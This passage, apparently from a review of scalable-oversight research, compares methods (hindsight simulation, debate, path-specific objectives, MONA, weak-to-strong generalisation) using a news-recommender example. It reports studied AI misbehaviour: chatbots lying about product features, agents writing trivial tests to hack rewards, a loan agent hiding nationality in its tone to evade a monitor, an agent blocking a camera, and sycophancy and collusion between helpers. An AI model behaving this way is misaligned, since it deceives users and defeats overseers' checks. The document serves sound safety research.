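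Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current methods of decomposition can handle the hardest parts of AI safety research. One part of a safety assessment might be judging how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next real model. Experts could disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Most proposals, however, assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how far this is true of safety research.

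They also doubt that anyone can correctly combine judgements of the parts into a judgement of the whole. Suppose an assessment needs ten claims to be true, and the evaluator rightly gives each a probability of 90%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 35%. If they are either all true or all false, the chance is 90%. If exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be that one, the chance is 0%. So she can judge each claim correctly and still not know whether to trust the assessment, because that depends on how the claims are related.

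Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, which would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. Reviewers would have less to read and fewer correlations to untangle. They could instead ask an agent to pick out the most important existing papers, but then they would have to trust its choice. However, a condensed version that reproduced mistaken conclusions would also score well, because the score measures agreement with the original conclusions.

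The editor can split her question into four: whether the readership changed, whether individual readers' opinions changed, whether the recommender caused either change, and whether the result is bad. An analyst with a comparison group could answer the first three, but the fourth is as hard to judge as before. The first three answers are also correlated. If moderates leave, a survey of the remaining readers will seem to show that opinions changed too, and an editor who treated the two findings as separate evidence would count the same change twice.

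### Waiting for the consequences

An evaluator who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the agent can influence her guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing her the outcome first. Waiting for real outcomes is slow and may expose people to harm, so their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates them. After a conversation, the user makes a decision, a language model predicts the result, and the evaluator rates the advice after seeing that prediction. The predicting model can work without seeing the conversation, so the agent gains nothing by making the future sound better than it is.

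Liang and colleagues tested this on chatbots that help customers shop. The chatbot can see the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. A customer scores −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with a lower score for paying more than necessary. During training, another language model played the customers and gave the ratings.

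When the ratings came immediately, one chatbot received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average score was −0.71. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings told customers that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When the ratings came after a simulated outcome, the average rating was only 0.41, but the customers' average score was 0.18.

Next, 200 people shopped with either a chatbot trained on immediate ratings or one trained on hindsight. They rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, and again after those who had bought a product learned whether it met the requirements.

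| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First satisfaction rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customers' average score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Nobody could have told from the first ratings alone which chatbot was better. Delaying the feedback clearly works in a case like this, where the customer soon finds out whether the television has 8K resolution and nobody disputes that the resolution matters. However, real people tested only the finished chatbots, and all the training feedback came from a model.

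The simulation may also be wrong. If it overrates a product, training will favour recommending it, even though the agent can't manipulate the simulator. Some inaccuracy seems tolerable, since customers still scored 0.12 when Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own, less accurate model to predict outcomes.

They also worked out how far ahead an evaluator needs to see. Suppose each period counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, with $\gamma$ less than 1. If she compares two courses of action by their results over the next $N$ periods, her estimate of the difference between them is off by at most

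$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one period. If each month counts for 90% as much as the month before, looking eight months ahead leaves 39% of the original uncertainty, and looking three years ahead leaves 2%.

The proof assumes that the person's preferences stay the same, but those of the news site's readers may change. After eight months the site can find out who has left and how opinions have moved, which no critic could have told the editor in the first week. But the readers who rate the feed then have also been reading it for eight months. If reading angry columns has made them like angry columns, they will be satisfied in hindsight too. Waiting makes their feedback better informed but less independent of the recommender.

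The site could reduce this problem by waiting for the facts and then asking people who had never used the feed to judge them, although their standards might differ from the readers'. Simulating the eight months would avoid testing the feed on real readers, but forecasting how tastes change is much harder than predicting whether a television meets a requirement. When Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried something similar with artificial users, their model predicted more than twice the true score for one recommender.

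### Does helping have to be easier than fooling?

Critique and debate rest on the hope that it is easier to help people judge than to fool them. Sceptics object that this would have to be true in almost every case, because an agent that optimises hard will find the exceptions. For the almost perfect evaluator from the second section, one output in 1,000 is a persuasive error that she prefers to every right answer. If a critic catches 99% of these errors, only one output in 100,000 still fools her. An agent that picks the best of 1,000 outputs then fools her about 1% of the time, down from 63%. This is a big improvement, but an agent that searches a hundred times as much, picking the best of 100,000 outputs, fools her 63% of the time again.

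Defenders reply that the advances that make agents more capable also make better critics. They add that oversight only has to work until AI systems can do useful safety research at roughly human level, because those systems may then help to find something better. People also judge the worst outcomes, such as large numbers of deaths, fairly reliably, so their mistakes may matter less than you'd expect from how many they make. This last argument requires that people understand what a plan would lead to, which the helper is supposed to explain.

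Discussion doesn't seem to favour the truth automatically, at least among AI judges. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven models discuss a debate after watching it. When all seven were copies of one model, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges who were wrong and outnumbered adopted it 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed: outnumbered judges gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time. A news site that wanted several AI critics would therefore probably do better with different models than with copies of one.

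Adding a helper also leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the evaluator. Its score still depends on what she believes about its behaviour, and it can now gain by misleading the helper as well. The two systems might even cooperate. For example, if the helper's reward also depended on her approval, both could do well by assuring her that everything was fine. Debate discourages this by making one side's win the other's loss, but that may not be enough for systems that pursue goals beyond a single debate.

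An AI critic that helps evaluators also needs a training signal. If evaluators reward the criticisms they find convincing, the critic learns to be convincing, and the original problem returns. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the critic on work whose flaws they already know. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), for example, contains solutions with and without flaws, annotated by experts, so a critic's score doesn't depend on whether it persuades an evaluator. But experts can annotate only the flaws they recognise, so the collection can't be used to train a critic to find errors that fool experts.

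The news site could reward its critic for warnings that later prove correct, such as a prediction that moderate readers will leave within three months. The editor's opinion of the warning wouldn't affect the reward. This would work only for harms that eventually appear in the site's records, and to train the critic, the site would have to let some of them happen.

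## Can an agent be trained so that the hard cases need not be judged?

The editor can learn more about her readers from a critic or a debate, but she still has to decide whether a change in them is good. Some researchers try to make that decision unnecessary. For example, if the recommender gains nothing by changing readers' politics, nobody has to decide which politics it should aim for.

### Scoring an action as if the reader hadn't changed

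Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed *path-specific objectives* for this purpose. The designers list the delicate parts of the world, such as readers' preferences, and score each action as if those parts had followed their default course. Let $a$ be the agent's action, $\bar{a}$ a default action, and $Z_a$ and $Z_{\bar{a}}$ the courses that the delicate part takes after each. If $U$ is the total reward, then

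$$\text{ordinary score} = \mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_a)\right], \qquad \text{path-specific score} = \mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})\right]$$

The agent's action still affects the rest of the world, so the agent still has a reason to do its job. But influencing the delicate part no longer raises its score, so the agent has no incentive to control that part.

Suppose a reader would click on 20 articles this month if the news recommender sent her a calm feed, and 18 if it sent her an angry one. The angry feed would also give her a taste for angry columns, so next month she would click 30 times instead of 20. Ordinary training counts all the clicks, so it favours the angry feed by 48 to 40. With a path-specific objective, the designers count next month's clicks as if randomly chosen articles had shaped her tastes. If she would click 20 times with those tastes, the calm feed scores 40 and the angry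 feed 38.

The paper's example is a small game in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is so slow that it earns only 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns 0 points and clears the way. An ordinary agent does this and collects the 10 points. A path-specific objective scores the short route as if the person were still blocking it, so pushing them gains the agent nothing and it takes the long route for 1 point.

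If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It responds to the delicate part of the world without using it as a means. It also has no reason to pull the person out. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a penalty of 11 points for barging would also solve this game. Their method is for cases where nobody can write such a penalty because nobody can say which changes are bad.

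They also tried it in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where copying the most accurate recommenders made readers' interests drift faster. They treated interests as delicate but loyalty to the site as something recommenders could try to influence, since a recommender may reasonably win readers by serving them well. When choosing which recommenders to copy, they scored each one as if interests had followed a default course. They tried three defaults: interests stay as they were at the start, change by a simple rule, or develop as they would under random recommendations.

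All three slowed the drift by a similar amount, though the random-recommendation default did slightly better. Recommendations stayed almost as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. But readers' interests kept drifting, because the simulation makes readers more interested in whatever they see. Even completely random recommendations changed their interests, and an accurate recommender changed them faster because it kept showing each reader the same topics.

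The user base also shifted about as fast as before, because the designers had chosen not to protect it. At the news site, this version would not stop moderates from leaving. The site could add loyalty to the list of delicate things, but then the recommender would get no reward for keeping readers by serving them well.

Outside a simulation, the path-specific score is hard to calculate. The site would need to know how often a reader would click after a month of angry columns if she still had the tastes of someone who had never seen them, and no such reader exists. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that experiments alone generally can't determine such quantities when effects span more than one step. So the site would need a model of how tastes develop, and such models have been unreliable even for artificial users.

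### Accidental influence

Removing an agent's incentive to influence the delicate part makes the agent safe only if that part is also *stable*, meaning that influence the agent has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut even when used as a mallet.

If the angry feed gets 22 clicks this month instead of 18, it wins by 42 to 40 even with the path-specific objective. The reader's tastes then change just as much as if the recommender had gained from changing them.

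Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influences from many directions. But they also say that the articles that most interest a user now might be the ones that would radicalise them. When the experiment switched some X users to the algorithmic feed, their political attitudes shifted, perhaps by accident, which is a reason to doubt that such beliefs are stable.

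A single example can show that something is unstable, but nobody has a general way to show that it is stable. The news site could at least look for examples of instability by giving one group of readers a recommender with no incentive to change them and seeing whether they change anyway.

### Penalising change

Another approach is to penalise the agent for having large effects. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe two earlier versions. *Relative reachability* penalises actions that leave the agent less able to reach desirable states of the world. *Attainable utility preservation* uses a set of extra goals and checks how much an action would alter the agent's ability to achieve them. If $Q_i(a)$ is how well the agent could do at goal $i$ after action $a$, and $a_0$ is a baseline action such as doing nothing, the penalty is

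$$\sum_i \left| Q_i(a) - Q_i(a_0) \right|$$

The designers scale this, multiply it by a number $\lambda$ and subtract it from the reward. In the ice cream game, the penalty for barging would have to exceed 9 points for the agent to take the long way. If $\lambda$ is too small, the penalty changes nothing, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing useful. Overman and Bayati point out that the original method offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

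A penalty also gives the agent a reason to leave people as they are. A recommender penalised for changing readers' opinions would withhold an article whose evidence would change their minds. If the penalty measured how far readers had moved from their original opinions, the recommender could even gain by keeping other people's arguments away from them. Krueger and colleagues therefore think it is often better for an agent to have no incentive to change people's preferences than to have an incentive to preserve them.

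One advantage of penalties over path-specific objectives is that penalties also cover accidental effects. If readers' views turn out to be unstable, a penalty might be safer, provided someone can measure the effects it is meant to limit.

### Moving agents between groups of readers

Krueger and colleagues proposed a simpler method, *context swapping*, which needs no model of how readers change. Several recommenders train in parallel on separate groups of readers and swap groups at every step. If one recommender makes its readers more predictable, the next one assigned to that group gets the benefit.

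Swapping worked in the two small tests, where it brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level of ordinary training. The exceptions were small populations that copied their best members very often, and in one of these the behaviour still appeared up to 20% of the time. Swapping didn't work in the news simulation.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt repeated that experiment and found a likely reason. Swapping slowed learning at first, so readers' interests drifted less. But it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and in this simulation accuracy itself causes drift. Each recommender also returned to the same readers every few steps, so it could still benefit from its earlier influence on them.

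### Replacing results with forecasts

Sebastian Farquhar later worked on a method that doesn't require anyone to list the delicate parts of the world. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is named after "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at step $i$ that maximises

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right]$$

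where $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$ and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's forecast, so the agent maximises

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

Here $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^{A}$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training rewards each step only if the overseer can see why it helps.

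MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent scores highly through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Designers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. This fails if they can't recognise the hacking, which MONA doesn't require them to do.

In the first of three experiments, a language model agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as tests that all had the same expected output. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on a separate set of good ones. With MONA, the agent's measured reward was lower, but its programs did much better on the good tests.

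Suppose, for example, that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, and the agent's program then earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. Ordinary training adds these rewards, so it favours trivial tests by 1.9 to 1.5. Under MONA, both kinds earn 0.9 when the agent writes them, so training favours neither and the outcome depends on what the model already tends to do. If trivial tests were slightly easier to get right and earned 0.95, MONA would also favour them.

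The second experiment was about hidden information. An agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

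The agent with ordinary training scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, and the monitor almost never objected. The agent conveyed the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income and needed careful consideration. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score.

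The monitor seems to have mattered less than this suggests. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent with ordinary training still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes one.

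In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the game when it sees the first box go in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with a box and then scores twice. An agent trained with MONA pushes in one box, as intended. The researchers also tested planning horizons between these two extremes and found that longer horizons made blocking the camera more likely, but also helped the agent finish the task when the overseer's forecasts were noisy.

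### What the overseer still has to get right

An agent trained with MONA has no incentive to prepare a trick for later, but it still has an incentive to make its present step look good. In the programming experiment, it could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. This takes a single step, so MONA doesn't prevent it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also give sycophancy as an example, since a flattering reply is rewarded at once.

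MONA would keep the news site's recommender from being rewarded for making readers angrier now so that they click more in six months. The later clicks wouldn't count, and the editor wouldn't reward a plan she couldn't see. But training would still favour an angry column that gets clicks today and looks acceptable to the editor. Eight months of such columns can change the readership without any plan to do so.

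Designers are supposed to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. This works when a harmful plan consists of recognisably harmful steps, but not when each step is harmless and they do harm only in total, as with the feed.

The overseer also must not base her approval on what the agent's action later causes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested what happens when approval does depend on this. In the loan experiment, they had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its rewrites, and nationality affected the decisions again.

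This conflicts with the previous section's advice to wait for the consequences. Showing evaluators a simulated outcome made shopping chatbots more honest, because their deception was confined to a single conversation. For agents that act over many steps, approval based on outcomes can reward the strategies that MONA is designed to exclude. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues therefore prefer forecasts, combined with other methods to catch single misleading steps. The editor can use her general knowledge of feeds, but if she scores each recommendation by its later effect on readership, the training is close to ordinary reinforcement learning again.

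The overseer can produce a forecast in several ways. The safest is to ask whether a step would help her finish the task herself, but this rules out any plan she couldn't carry out. She can instead ask whether the step would help if the agent continued the task, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues expect will often be the right choice. She could also commission a research team or set up a prediction market. Traders might notice a hidden code in the loan application and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning the code, and the overseer would then reward the trick without understanding it.

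A short horizon is also easy to undo by accident. In Krueger and colleagues' small tests, copying the best performers favoured programs that invested in later rounds, even when the copying happened after every step. One possible reason is that a program that invests now probably also invested in the previous round, so it is already benefiting when the scores are compared. A news site that trained its recommenders with MONA and then kept whichever had the most clicks after six months could bring back the long-run incentive.

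MONA's main drawback is weaker performance. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who approved only moves she understood would probably not have rewarded it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accept weaker performance for future systems whose mistakes could be catastrophic. But in 2025 they advised against using MONA on existing systems, because the risks were still small and designers could usually detect and correct reward hacking.

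Their experiments used forecasts the researchers had designed, so the results don't show how well MONA works when a model has to learn what an overseer would approve. Heath (2026) began to test this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original released data, a neural network with ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of games. A network trained with MONA and perfect approval never blocked it, and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple learned classifiers, his best agent also never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games.

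That may only mean that the agent hadn't learned much. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or learn to block the camera, so the pilot doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

### Training on the cases people can judge

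The third approach is to train the agent only on cases people can judge, without changing its incentives, and hope that what it learns carries over to the cases they can't. For example, the editor could rate feeds that are full of false headlines and hope that the recommender learns more generally not to mislead readers.

Burns and colleagues first tested a version of this in 2023, in an experiment that *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises. They used a model at the level of GPT-2, standing in for people, to label training examples for one at the level of GPT-4, standing in for a future system that people can't fully supervise. Although the strong model was trained only to match the weak model's labels, it did better than the weak model. It recovered a substantial part of the gap between the weak model's score and the score it would have reached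 with correct labels. If those scores were 60% and 90%, for instance, a score of 80% would recover two thirds of the gap.

A plausible explanation is that the strong model has already learned much of what it needs, and the labels mostly specify which task to do. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports this with a mathematical analysis of simplified networks, in which weak supervision draws out features that the strong model learned during its earlier training. If so, flawed human feedback could still produce good behaviour, as long as the model has learned enough about the task and the feedback steers it in roughly the right direction.

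But more of the same feedback can remove the benefit. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites large experiments in which the student stopped outperforming its teacher once it had trained on enough of the teacher's labels. This resembles the humped curves from the second section, since in both cases a model that trains long enough on a flawed signal learns its flaws.

One way to avoid this is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate whether each of the weak teacher's labels is correct, using the teacher's internal activity. Students trained on the labels rated likely to be correct matched, and sometimes beat, students trained on correct answers. This held for general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. Earlier methods had fallen short of training on correct answers. Using the improved student to teach the next one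 brought further gains.

This is an impressive result, but in all those areas somebody knows the right answers, so researchers can find out which labels to trust. Nobody has a comparable record of when the editor was right about her readership. Her mistakes may also be harder for a student to avoid than a small model's. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which contains many common human errors that the models may easily reproduce.

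### From easy cases to hard ones

People can judge some cases better than others, so it matters whether training on easy cases helps with hard ones. The evidence is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) lists work from 2024 in which training on easy examples was almost as good as training on hard ones, but its own experiments found much less transfer. Earlier studies often relied on human ideas of difficulty, while these experiments measured how hard each question was for language models. Models sometimes struggle with tasks that people find easy, such as counting.

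Transfer also depends on how the hard cases differ from the easy ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on 802 fairly simple problems. Nearly every training method improved results on more complex problems of the same form, such as plans with more steps. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, the training helped hardly at all or made results worse.

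This is discouraging for the news site, because judging a slow change in readership is a different kind of task from judging a headline. The editor can check a headline against the facts, but to judge a change in readership she must weigh effects on thousands of people over many months. The recommender might learn to avoid whatever she would recognise as misleading instead of learning not to mislead, since both fit all her marks equally well.

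Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty in AI safety research. Suppose people want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Nobody can score that reliably, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks are similar, and an agent that predicts the results well may understand a lot about what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent has learned to predict something else.

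Some people expect that training on more and more tasks with checkable answers will eventually produce good judgement everywhere. They can point to the fact that models already write well, although no program can mark an essay. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so the training signal for it was reliable. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence of how models will do on tasks where the signal is wrong.

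The deeper problem is checking whether the approach has worked. In the weak-to-strong experiments, researchers could compare the student's answers with correct ones, but they have no correct answers for the cases this approach is meant for. Bowkis and colleagues propose either understanding generalisation well enough to predict it or improving people's judgement of the real task, which is the aim of critics and debate. In the meantime, they suggest practising on research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. Researchers can then compare the model's answers with results it wasn't trained on, and see which kinds of training carry over.

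The news site could do something similar with its experiments on readers. It could train a model on some feeds and test whether the model predicts which other feeds made readers believe more false claims. It couldn't do the same for the direction of readers' politics, because it has no agreed answers to test the model against.

### What each approach assumes and gives up

| Approach | What it assumes | What it gives up |
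|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objectives | Designers can list the delicate parts and model their default course, and accidental influence is harmless | Reward for changing people, even for the better |
| MONA | The overseer can judge each step and forecast how useful it will be | Good plans that the overseer can't foresee |
| Generalisation from easier cases | What the agent learns from cases people can judge carries over to the rest | A direct check on the cases that matter most |

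Path-specific objectives and MONA both stop an agent from gaining by influencing certain parts of the future. A path-specific objective removes only the gains that come through the delicate parts, so the recommender can still plan ahead to keep readers by serving them well. MONA removes nearly all later gains. It is simpler to apply because nobody has to model how readers' tastes would have developed, but the overseer has to supply the foresight that the agent no longer gets from training.

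Of the three approaches, generalisation gives up the least performance if it works, and it is the only one that could teach an agent to judge better than its evaluator. This requires a right answer for the agent to find, so generalisation is better suited to questions like whether the aether exists than to matters like the politics of a readership.

A path-specific objective seems the best fit for that question, since it doesn't require the recommender to aim for any particular politics. But someone still has to decide whether the recommender's accidental influence is harmless. If an experiment shows that it makes readers slightly more conservative, the site's operators have to judge whether that is bad. They can avoid that judgment only if the shift is so small that nobody would mind it in either direction.
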